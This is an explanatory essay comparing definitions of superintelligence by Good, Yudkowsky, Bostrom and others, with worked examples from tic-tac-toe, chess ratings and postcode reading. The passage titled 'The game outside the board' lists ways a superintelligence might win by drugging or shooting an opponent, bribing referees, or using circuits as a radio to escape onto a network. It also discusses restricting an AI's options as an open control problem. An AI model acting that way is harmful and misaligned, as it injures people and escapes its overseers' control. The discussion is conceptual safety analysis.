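# Superintelligence defined as strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain

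## Early definitions and the terms they use

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical machine that thinks better than humans do. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks. Pocket calculators multiply faster than any accountant, and computers have had the upper hand at chess since IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. These machines aren't called superintelligent because the term means being better than people at thinking in general, whatever the problem. A definition has to state this as a condition that a machine could meet or fail. The best-known early definition requires a machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity, which is impossible in tic-tac-toe because people can already play it perfectly.

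### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician and statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. He had presented the paper's contents at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963, completed a first draft that April, and amended it slightly in May 1964.

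The idea is older than Good's 1965 definition. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and a 1959 passage in which Good imagined a machine capable enough to design a better one. Neither remark sets a standard as the 1965 definition does by requiring the machine to *far* surpass *any* person at *all* intellectual activities.

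Good wanted the definition for an argument. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses everyone at all such activities also surpasses everyone at designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This argument requires the machine to surpass people only at machine design. A machine that did so but was bad at writing poetry could start the explosion just as well, so the definition is much stricter than the conclusion requires.

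Good also seems to have thought that ultraintelligence was a short step from human ability. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His definition has lasted, although that forecast was wrong.

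Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's definition in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, Bostrom (1998) relaxed Good's "all" to "practically every field". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, opened a long paper on the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph. His own definition is in *Superintelligent*, a short reference entry that identifies Good's ultraintelligence as the same concept. He wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, under *Advanced agent properties*, a page about the abilities that would make a machine powerful enough to need special safety thinking. The entry was last edited on 9 June 2016, and the discussion site LessWrong now keeps a copy.

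### Domains, levels and comparisons

Arguments about these definitions draw on a small vocabulary, and most of the disagreements are easier to follow with it in hand.

A *cognitive domain* is a class of problems that some person or program solves by thinking. The Arbital entry *Cognitive domain* gives the example of a robotic car. The car works in the domain of driving legally and safely in a city, and its route-planning component works in a domain within that one, finding efficient paths through a network. There is no official list of domains, so anyone can define them broadly or narrowly. Arbital also describes a domain as an "allegedly compact unit of knowledge", where "allegedly" suggests that people may disagree about what counts as a single domain. The choice matters because people already make no mistakes in many narrow domains, such as adding two one-digit numbers.

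A *narrow* system performs well in one domain or a few, while a *general* one performs well across many. The standard example of a narrow system is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a rating scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that classes AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. The standard example of a general system is a human being, who can learn Go, drive a car and file a tax return. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* gives two possible readings of the contrast. One is that a single shared ability, general intelligence, explains why people outdo chimpanzees in so many apparently different fields. The other is that people use the one tool they have on everything, and a specialised design would make a better engineer than a general mind.

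The line between narrow and general AI is also less sharp than the terms suggest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the Morris scheme for treating generality as either-or, and proposed five grades of breadth instead. Few people would dispute that AlphaGo is narrow, though. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, excludes it from superintelligence by definition, along with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

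*Performance level* means how well a system does within a domain. Chess has an unusually good scale for this, the Elo rating. A player who leads by D points should collect a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points in a long match. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an online essay, gives ratings of about 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best human, roughly 2850 for Deep Blue and about 3700 for the best current programs. At those ratings, Deep Blue would take some 52 per cent of the points against the best human, and a current program more than 99 per cent. (The second figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.) Deep Blue and the current programs are all better than every human, but by very different margins. The Morris scheme puts them all in the same level, because it sorts systems by the share of people they outperform, from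 more than 50 per cent for "competent" through 90 for "expert" and 99 for "virtuoso" up to everyone for "superhuman".

Good recognised that a single win is weak evidence of a machine's level of ability. A chess machine might occasionally beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which Good called a hollow victory. His 1965 paper suggested shuffling the back-row pieces before each game so that memorised openings would be useless.

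*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance in a domain and the best possible performance. In chess it is at least about 860 rating points, because programs already play that far above the best human. It may be much larger, since nobody has worked out what perfect chess looks like. In some domains the headroom is zero, so even a far more intelligent system could not outperform the best humans.

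The *comparison group* is the set of humans a machine has to beat. Good's was "any man however clever", one at a time. This already demands more than beating the cleverest person alive, because the machine must face the best Go player at Go and the best number theorist at number theory. Genewein and colleagues require still more: a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A machine could pass Good's test and still lose to one of these groups. They specify a date because people with better tools perform better, so an undated comparison group would get harder to beat as technology improved. In the extreme case, the humans could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

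*Perfect play* always secures the best result a player can force against the strongest opponent, whether that is a win or a draw. Two perfect players at tic-tac-toe always draw. Perfect play does not necessarily win as often as possible against weak opponents. According to Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, which draws on a column by Martin Gardner, a machine may beat novices more often with reckless lines than with safe ones, which tend to end in draws.

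### The puzzle

Read literally, Good's definition can never be met, because it requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass everybody in every intellectual activity. Many children learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and even the most capable machine possible can do no better than draw against them.

The reasoning has nothing to do with machines in particular. Fix a domain and write s(x) for how well x performs in it and m for the best performance possible. Good's condition says that for every domain and every person h, the machine M must satisfy

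s(M) ≥ s(h) + k,

where k is some positive margin that stands for "far". If a person already performs perfectly, then s(h) = m, and the condition becomes s(M) ≥ m + k. That asks for better than the best possible. One such domain is enough to sink the definition.

The word "far" makes the condition fail even in domains where human performance is imperfect, if the room for improvement is smaller than k. If a careful bookkeeper adds 999 of every 1,000 short columns of figures correctly, a machine that never errs is better by only one column in a thousand, which nobody would describe as far surpassing the bookkeeper.

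The machine might instead win by distracting or bribing the child, or by redrawing the board while she looks out of the window. The puzzle rules this out because it concerns logical tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* defines a logical game as one that we treat, for the sake of a thought experiment, as having only its mathematical structure, as if the universe contained only the board and two players and the rules were the laws of physics. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich when it is too large and irregular for us to search out all the best strategies, and when its known workings do not let us easily rule outcomes out. Its list of domains in order of richness places real-world tic-tac-toe above logical chess and even logical Go.

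Good obviously did not have tic-tac-toe in mind. The paper discusses machine design, language, memory and chess, and "all the intellectual activities" can be read as a whole, so that the machine only has to be far ahead overall. That reading makes the definition possible to satisfy, but it requires a rule for weighing a draw at tic-tac-toe against a lead in theorem proving, and Good offered none. The literal reading still matters, because if nothing can satisfy a definition, any claim about what an ultraintelligent machine would do is a claim about an empty category. People will repair the wording for themselves, probably in different ways, and two of them can then disagree about whether a system qualifies without noticing that they are using different tests.

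The contradiction is easy to avoid. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, calls a general system superhuman if it outperforms a human player in at least one game, is never outperformed in any game, and never uses a strategy that human experts would judge below average. This definition allows draws at tic-tac-toe, but it drops Good's requirement that the system be far better than humans. A system that was slightly better than people at Go and tied with them at everything else would qualify. It is harder to write a definition that allows ties but still requires a large lead wherever one is possible.

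Writers have taken four main positions on what superintelligence means. Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or at least optimal, meaning that no improvement is possible. Bostrom also requires a large margin over humans, but not in every domain, so a superintelligence could tie with people, or even lose to them, in a few fields. Genewein and colleagues use a measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages performance over a vast range of tasks into one score, and they count a system as superintelligent if that score is very high, however it does on any one task. Sceptics deny that any general ranking above humans exists, because they think ability is always ability at something in particular. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) states in its title the practical advice that goes with this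 view.

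## Strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every domain

Yudkowsky adds a clause to his definition to cover tic-tac-toe. A system is superintelligent if it is "either 'strongly superhuman', or else at least 'optimal', across all cognitive domains". The first half is Good's requirement of a large lead over everybody. The optimality clause removes that requirement wherever the system already performs as well as anything could. Both terms belong to a graded list of performance levels, and Arbital has two such lists that don't quite match.

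### The two lists of levels

The shorter list, in the same entry as the definition, grades performance in a single domain. The lowest level, subhuman or infrahuman, is worse than most humans. A par-human system does about as well as most humans, better in some respects and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system is better than all humans by a significant margin, and an optimal system performs as well as possible. Deep Blue was at most weakly superhuman at chess when it beat Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, while current chess programs are strongly superhuman.

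Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* has the longer list, with eight levels. It compares an AI with its programmers or operators, who want to know what the AI might do that they could not. Most of the examples come from the history of computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
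| Infrahuman | The AI is weaker than its operators but has some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The AI wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI matches exceptionally competent humans | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The AI always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the AI's performance | Chess in about 2016 |
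| Strongly superhuman | The AI is far beyond the human level | Arithmetic at computer speed; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | The AI's performance is perfect | Checkers in 2007 |

The date for "efficient" comes from chess matches in which a person and a program play as a team. By about 2016 these teams were starting to lose to programs playing alone.

Arbital describes strong superhumanity in two ways. In the first, the domain's ceiling is so high that a machine can outperform people by orders of magnitude. Arithmetic is a simple domain, but a computer can do it billions of times faster than a person. In the second, people haven't grasped the important patterns in the domain, so the way the machine wins shocks them. Human Go masters had thought they were "one or two stones below God" (a stone is an extra piece the weaker player gets at the start as a handicap). After AlphaGo, they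 put the distance at three or four. A machine can fit the first description without the second, as a calculator does when it beats people at arithmetic by an enormous margin without shocking them.

The lists also differ in whom the machine has to beat. Suppose three club players write a chess program that beats them every time but loses to grandmasters. By the longer list, the program is superhuman relative to its makers. The shorter list has no level for it, because it is far better than most humans but not better than all of them. The longer list also has no level for Deep Blue, which in 1997 was slightly better than the world champion. That is more than "high-human" and less than "always wins".

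In both lists, "optimal" is the only level that compares a system with the best possible performance in a domain rather than with people. The shorter list places it at the top, above strongly superhuman, but according to Arbital the order can change from one domain to another. People learn to play tic-tac-toe optimally after a little practice, so optimal play there isn't superhuman. The definition needs the "or" to cover both tic-tac-toe and chess, where programs are strongly superhuman but not known to be optimal.

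### The rule in symbols

The definition uses the terms of the shorter list, so the humans to beat are all humans. Fix a domain and, as before, write s(M) for the machine's score, m for the best possible score and k for the margin that counts as "far". Write h for the best score of any human. Good's rule was s(M) ≥ h + k. Yudkowsky's is

s(M) ≥ h + k, or s(M) = m.

No score can exceed m, so this is the same as

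s(M) ≥ min(h + k, m).

The pass mark is the best human score plus the margin, or the best possible score if that is lower. The margin has to vary between domains, if only because people measure chess in rating points and sprint arithmetic in seconds. With a margin of 400 points, the pass mark in chess is 2837 + 400 = 3237, and the best current programs easily exceed it. In tic-tac-toe the best human score already equals the best possible score, so a machine passes if it never loses.

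This definition removes the contradiction in Good's wording, because the pass mark is never higher than the best possible score. One machine may still be unable to reach every pass mark at once, depending on what counts as a domain. The definition becomes much stricter if domains can be very small. For example, if a single chess position that any master knows how to hold for a draw counts as a domain, the human score there is already the best possible. A program that misplays that position is then not superintelligent, even if it beats every master over a whole game. With small enough domains, a superintelligence must do perfectly everything that any person can do perfectly. This requirement is close to a separate property Yudkowsky calls efficiency, the absence of errors that a human could see.

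### Logical tic-tac-toe, move by move

Anyone can check by hand that nothing beats a careful child at tic-tac-toe. Number the squares like the keys of a telephone, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row, and let X open in the corner, at 1. According to Scientific American, this is the strongest opening, because only one of O's eight replies is safe, the centre. The other seven all lose within a few moves. (Some are mirror images of others, so there are only four cases.)

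| O's reply | X's second move | O must block at | X's third move | X then threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or, mirrored, 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 or, mirrored, 7 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 and 8 |
| 6 or, mirrored, 8 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 and 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 and 5 |

The moves in each row are for the first reply named there. In every case X ends up with two ways to complete a line, and O can block only one.

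If O takes the centre instead, X's trickiest reply is the opposite corner, 9. O then has to avoid the two remaining corners. If O takes 3, X must block at 7, which also threatens to win at both 4 and 8. So O plays an edge, say 2, and each player then has to block the other until the board fills up in a draw: X at 8, O at 7, X at 3, O at 6, X at 4. A bright child can learn this in about an hour, and even the most powerful machine can then only draw against her.

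Many children haven't learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so some strategies work better against them than others. A novice has seven losing replies to a corner opening but only four to a centre opening. Scientific American describes a riskier strategy, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row. A novice opens at 8, and the machine replies at 3, which loses to an expert who answers at 9. But the novice will probably be tempted by 4, which seems to set up two traps. The machine then takes 9, forces a block at 6, and takes 5, which guarantees a win. A player who could guess each opponent's habits would win more often than one who merely never lost, and most people are not very good at such guessing. There is therefore no room for improvement at never losing tic-tac-toe, but there is some at beating as many novices as possible. Which of these a machine must master to be called optimal depends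 on what "optimal" means.

### The game outside the board

In a real game, Yudkowsky writes, a superintelligence with a strong goal of winning might sabotage the other player. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists many ways to win a real game of chess. The player could annoy the opponent, bribe her with candy or a promise to lose future games, drug her, or shoot her. He could move the pieces when she isn't looking, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that she appears to have cheated. The most exotic suggestion is to force badly designed circuits to work as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent there. The mildest is to play a legal move that is likely to fool this particular opponent, as a player might do against a novice at tic-tac-toe.

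A logical game excludes all of this by stipulation. Yudkowsky thinks we generally have to imagine a domain to get one that is indisputably narrow, as with logical tic-tac-toe, because everything in the real universe acts on everything else. Even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon. The pebble argument is weak on its own. Arbital concedes that nobody could use the pebble's pull on the Moon to achieve anything, and an influence matters for strategy only if it is big and predictable enough to exploit.

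The better argument is that we are bad at listing what a cleverer player could exploit, so Arbital restates the claim as one about our uncertainty. Its baseline is a machine that can only report what can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. It proposes, without a calculation, that we give any superintelligence with more complicated options than that at least a one-in-three chance of finding strategies we can't foresee. Limiting a machine's communication to choosing a digit from 1 to 9 removes nearly everything on the list of ways to cheat at chess, and it's reasonable to think that this makes a difference. The entry treats restricting an AI's options severely enough to make its domain narrow as an open problem, because researchers also have to know that they have succeeded.

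"Tic-tac-toe" names at least two domains, the logical game and the wider contest to be declared the winner. A machine that drugs its opponent does better than the child at the wider contest, but hasn't played the logical game any better. A superintelligence has to be optimal at the logical game and strongly superhuman at the wider contest, if that contest has enough headroom.

A rich domain doesn't always leave much room to outperform humans, because a domain can be too irregular for us to search and still be one where nobody can do well. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the AI research group AI Impacts, distinguishes two ways this room can be small. A task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it can be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, which AI Impacts suggests may be true of predicting the behaviour of the human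 brain. The simplest example of a hard task is calling a fair coin. A child gets half the calls right on average, which is already optimal, so a superintelligence could only match her.

### Powerful but bounded

A superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense has finite intelligence and speed, and it can't bring about every outcome someone could describe. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. He warns against taking comfort in these limits, since a supernova's heat is also finite and a flame-retardant jumpsuit wouldn't protect anyone from it.

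The definition allows for these limits in large domains. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any physical machine to examine, so perfect play may never be possible. A superintelligence only has to be far better at Go than the best human, so it can still make mistakes in theoretically won positions. In small domains, where being far better than the best human may be impossible, it must perform optimally.

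### When there is little room to improve

Suppose the domain is reading handwritten postcodes. In a large test, the best human reads 98 per cent of the codes correctly and a machine reads 99.9 per cent. All of the codes are legible, so 100 per cent is possible. Is the machine good enough in this domain to meet the definition of superintelligence?

Read literally, the definition does not count the machine as superintelligent, however well it does in physics or Go. The machine leads by 1.9 percentage points. If "far" means at least five points, then h + k is 103 per cent, which is impossible, so the pass mark becomes the best possible score, 100 per cent. The machine misses that by one envelope in a thousand, so it is neither strongly superhuman nor optimal. The wording is at fault, because the optimality clause covers domains with no headroom but not those with only a little.

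The size of the gap depends on the unit of measurement. If we count errors instead of correct answers, the human makes twenty per thousand and the machine makes one, and a twentyfold reduction sounds like a large margin. The chess rating formula gives a similar impression. If we treat each reader's success rate as a result against the pile of envelopes, 98 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 676 rating points over the pile and 99.9 per cent to a lead of about 1,200. The difference of some 520 points would be an overwhelming advantage in chess. A perfect score is infinitely high on this scale, so the domain has unlimited headroom. Changing the scale can therefore make the machine count as strongly superhuman, but it can't replace the optimality clause, because two players who never lose at tic-tac-toe are level on any scale based on results.

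A third option is to define "far" statistically. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems in levels, requires a superintelligence to beat teams of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks tested (along with other conditions, such as sustained self-improvement). For each family, the test divides the average difference in quality between the machine and the experts by the standard error (the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, divided by the square root of the number of tasks). The result must reach a threshold such as 2, which corresponds to roughly 95 per cent confidence.

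The postcode machine passes this test with about 230 envelopes, if its errors and the human's are independent. But a machine that read 98.1 per cent would also pass with about 150,000 envelopes. A significant difference is one that chance probably didn't produce, and with enough data even a tiny lead becomes significant, so this margin can't define "strongly". The rule also has the same problem as Good's original definition. If the machine and the experts both play tic-tac-toe perfectly, every difference is zero, the spread is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. No system could pass unless the people who assemble the tests left such games out.

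The most direct repair is to accept nearly optimal performance. Choose a small tolerance e and lower the ceiling in the rule from m to m − e. With a tolerance of 0.2 points the postcode machine passes. The tolerance needs a safeguard, though. If e were three points, a machine that read 97 per cent would pass while the best human read 98, and it would be strange to call a machine superintelligent because it was slightly worse than a person. Adding the condition that the machine must at least match the best human prevents this:

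s(M) ≥ max(h, min(h + k, m − e)).

Most people probably take the definition to mean this, but it adds a second number to argue about.

Yudkowsky notes that people discussing a hypothetical superintelligence usually imagine the result of an intelligence explosion, or the limit that a long period of progress approaches. He could also use this to defend the literal wording, but the defense seems weak, because even such a system might misread an envelope that a more careful reader could get right. A bounded system has limited effort, and if removing the last error in a thousand takes more effort than it is worth, a sensible system will leave it in. Physical computers also fail at random now and then, so an error rate of exactly zero over an unlimited number of envelopes may be impossible for any machine. In that case either no machine can pass, or "the best possible score" has to mean the best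 that a physical machine could get.

### The wording of the 2025 book

In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use "artificial superintelligence" for an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". The postcode machine easily meets this definition. No particular margin is required, so 99.9 per cent is enough, and even a tie would be only one exception among many tasks. The definition is also looser than the 2016 one in more important ways. A system slightly better than people at nearly everything would qualify, and "almost" doesn't specify which exceptions are acceptable. They might be tic-tac-toe and coin-calling, or theorem proving and military strategy.

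The first chapter defines superintelligence more carefully, as being "much more capable" than people at "almost every" problem of prediction or steering, "at least, those problems where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". This definition again requires a large margin, and it now includes a reason for exempting some problems.

The book divides intelligence into prediction, which means anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, the book's companion website, explains that predictions can be scored objectively. One possible score is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If she thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and reports 80 per cent, she scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the website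 gives 0.64 because it leaves out the second term). If she reports 100 per cent, she averages 0.8, so this score rewards exaggeration. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes that incentive, because a forecaster who was certain and wrong gets a score of minus infinity.

The logarithmic score also lets us measure how much room there is to improve. If the available evidence makes rain 80 per cent likely, the best possible average score is about −0.500. A person who says 75 per cent averages about −0.507, so no machine could do much better than her on this question. Steering has no such universal score, since two equally skilled drivers may be heading for different towns. We can judge how well someone steers only once we have specified the destination.

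The chapter's wording avoids the postcode problem, provided that "substantially" and "much" refer to the same margin. If two points isn't substantial room for improvement, the test doesn't apply to postcodes. If it is, a lead of nearly two points should count as much better. The problem returns only if someone sets a lower bar for "substantially" than for "much".

The 2016 definition requires a superintelligence to play perfect tic-tac-toe, but the chapter's newer definition doesn't. Under the newer one, a system could lose to a child at tic-tac-toe, or misread half the postcodes, and still be superintelligent, though such a system may be unlikely. It's also unclear whether "almost every" still applies to problems where there is plenty of room to outperform people. If it does, a superintelligence could be worse than people at a few important things, which the 2016 definition doesn't allow.

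*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives another version. It uses "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. Individuals and real-world groups are "completely unable to compete" with a superintelligent AI in "any practically important domain". This definition drops "almost", adds groups to the comparison, and exempts domains such as tic-tac-toe because they have little practical importance. The website describes its definitions as very rough and says that the book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably.

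Postcodes matter in practice, at least to a post office, so the test applies again to the machine that reads 99.9 per cent of them correctly. Whether people can compete with it depends on how the two are compared. A post office choosing between the machine and the best human at the same price would choose the machine, so no human would ever get the contract. But on about 98 per cent of individual envelopes, the best human would do as well as the machine.

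## Far better than humans in nearly every domain

Bostrom's definition, the most often quoted, has no optimality clause and doesn't need one, because a superintelligence in this sense may fail to outdo people in a few domains. In 1998 Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

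### The wordings and the chess program

Bostrom defined superintelligence again in at least three later works. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) kept the breadth of the 1998 definition but required a larger lead over humans. The short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) replaced "practically every field" with "every significant cognitive domain". The later book of the same title gives two definitions, one in chapter 2 and a looser one in chapter 3.

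| Version | Size of the lead | Humans to beat | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | "much smarter" | The best human brains | "practically every field" |
| 2003 | Vastly better | The best human brains | "practically every field" |
| 2009 | Vastly better | The best human brains | "every significant cognitive domain" |
| 2014, chapter 2 | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
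| 2014, chapter 3 | "greatly outperform" | "the best current human minds" | "many very general cognitive domains" |

Every version requires a large lead over humans, but none quantifies it. They differ more in the range of abilities they require. A system far ahead of everyone in science, engineering and business but very poor at conversation would meet the last wording and probably fail the 1998 one, which mentions social skills. Bostrom concedes that the last wording is "still quite vague".

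Chess programs are Bostrom's standard example of systems that don't count as superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom excluded Deep Blue because it was smart only at chess and, even there, was not vastly better than the best humans. The 2014 example is Deep Fritz, a commercial program that beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, and Bostrom excludes it only because it is narrow. Today's programs, rated some 860 points above the best human, also fall short only because they are narrow. Bostrom accepts the term "superintelligence" for a single field as long as the speaker names the field, so an "engineering superintelligence" would be far better than the best engineers but might be useless at everything else.

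### Who decides which domains count

Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to only draw with humans at tic-tac-toe. Hardly anyone cares who is best at the game, so it is not a domain "of interest", and even if it were, "virtually" would allow the exception. These phrases also allow small failures in domains that do matter, such as occasionally misreading a postcode, which a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition does not.

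The drawback of "nearly every" is that somebody has to list the domains and decide how many failures are acceptable. Suppose a system is far ahead of people in every field except medicine, where it is about as good as an ordinary doctor. On a list of twenty broad fields it passes nineteen, or 95 per cent, so "virtually all" seems a fair description. If a hospital splits medicine into thirty branches, the same system passes only 19 of 49, or 39 per cent. It fails Yudkowsky's rule on both lists, because that rule allows no failures.

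Interest is also a poor guide to what matters because it changes. Few people care how well anyone can attack a particular cipher until that cipher protects their bank account. A list based on psychology might be steadier. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition to help ground claims about progress in evidence. But it covers what an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person) should be able to match. A perfect result would show that a system had caught up with people everywhere on the list. It would not show how far ahead the system was or how many domains were exceptions.

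Tests can already show that a chess program isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. They can't settle a close case until people agree on which domains count, how far a system must exceed humans in them, and in how many it may fall short. Bostrom specifies none of these.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. At 10,000 times human speed, three seconds with a book is equivalent to more than eight hours of human reading, and a four-hour afternoon is equivalent to about twenty working years, enough time to write a doctoral thesis.

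Whether a mind that thinks like a human but much faster counts as superintelligent depends on how it is scored. If the test has a time limit, the fast mind beats everyone at almost any task that rewards thought. If only the quality of the final answer counts, however long it takes, it ties with a patient human, except on tasks too long for a human lifetime.

*Collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

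This fits poorly with Bostrom's earlier papers, which held that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they are not integrated enough to be "intellects", and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Nobody could have one with MegaEarth either, but the 2014 book counts it as a "loosely integrated" collective superintelligence, so integration is no longer a requirement.

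It's also unclear how much the extra geniuses would achieve. Readers argued about this at length in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group. One reader had counted significant advances on four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, which would mean the total number of advances hardly changed. An experimental physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. He said the first graphene experiments were fairly simple, and each one since had been harder than the last. He also doubted that a scientific establishment cut back to its size in the 1700s could keep up the present rate of progress. The physicist's explanation seems more convincing to me than the flat total, because lists of great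 advances tend to give each century about the same amount of space.

*Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom says a quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. In the reading group's summary, it can do things people can't do in practice but isn't necessarily better or faster at what people can do. If that is right, it might only match us in most of the domains we care about, in which case it would not meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence. However, the book's wording suggests a broader lead.

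Bostrom argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each eventually build the other two, so in the long run they can all achieve the same things. They still need different tests, because speed can be measured with a stopwatch, while testing quality requires problems that humans can't solve but whose answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs. Many domains of interest have few such problems.

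### Which humans to beat

According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, there is no such thing as "human level", because people differ enormously at any kind of mental work. The essay reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the collective expertise of humanity. A system that matched the top expert in essentially every field would be only "full AGI", even though no human has ever had that range. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between AGI and their threshold for superintelligence, and Bostrom would not call it superintelligent because it has no large lead over the best humans.

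Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" compares AI systems with individual humans and rates them on performance and breadth. The top level for general systems, artificial superintelligence, requires a system to outperform 100 per cent of humans at a wide range of tasks. It sets no minimum margin, so a system only slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify.

The claim that a system beats everyone is hard to test by sampling. If a system beats 299 people picked at random, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would beat at least 99 per cent of the population. Showing in the same way that it beats all but one person in eight billion would take about 24 billion contests, which is more than there are people. The alternative is to find the best person and test the system against them. That works in chess, where ratings identify the best player, but there are no such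 ratings for skills like comforting a grieving friend.

Even in board games, people apply the top levels differently. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid and places Deep Blue and AlphaGo at "virtuoso", one step below the top. Another 2024 paper, on AI's impact on billions of lives, rates AlphaGo as superhuman. By the percentages alone, a program that beats the world champion belongs at the top, though a cautious grader could object that winning one six-game match doesn't prove Deep Blue would have won the next.

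Genewein and colleagues compare systems with groups of people because one superintelligence might run as millions of copies at once, which makes it unclear whether to compare it with a person or a company. Their bar of tens of thousands of experts, limited to 2010 technology, is high enough that the choice doesn't matter. They add that the system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would then have about a year to outperform 20,000 experts working for the full ten years, a total of 200,000 years of expert work.

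The humans may organise themselves in whatever way works best, including by leaving the job to one gifted person. Some tasks can't be split among many people, so the standard for writing a novel is the best novelist. Bostrom, for example, doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have written *In Search of Lost Time*.

Nobody will ever run this test, because paying 20,000 experts $100,000 a year for a decade would cost $20 billion per problem, and they would have to forget everything invented since 2010. Historical records are the practical substitute, since they show what whole research fields managed in a decade. Genewein and colleagues mention the 2026 proof by OpenAI's agents that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Mathematicians had worked on the underlying problem for decades without settling it. The proof is strong evidence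 about mathematics, although surely far fewer than tens of thousands of people had worked seriously on the problem, and it is no evidence about the rest of "virtually all tasks".

### Human obsolescence

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no imaginary experts. Write g(M) for the system's score on some general measure of ability, and g(M + H) for its score when it works with a large group of people. The system is superintelligent if

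g(M + H) ≈ g(M),

which means that the people add virtually nothing. The rule handles tic-tac-toe without an extra clause, because a perfect player gains nothing from a child's advice.

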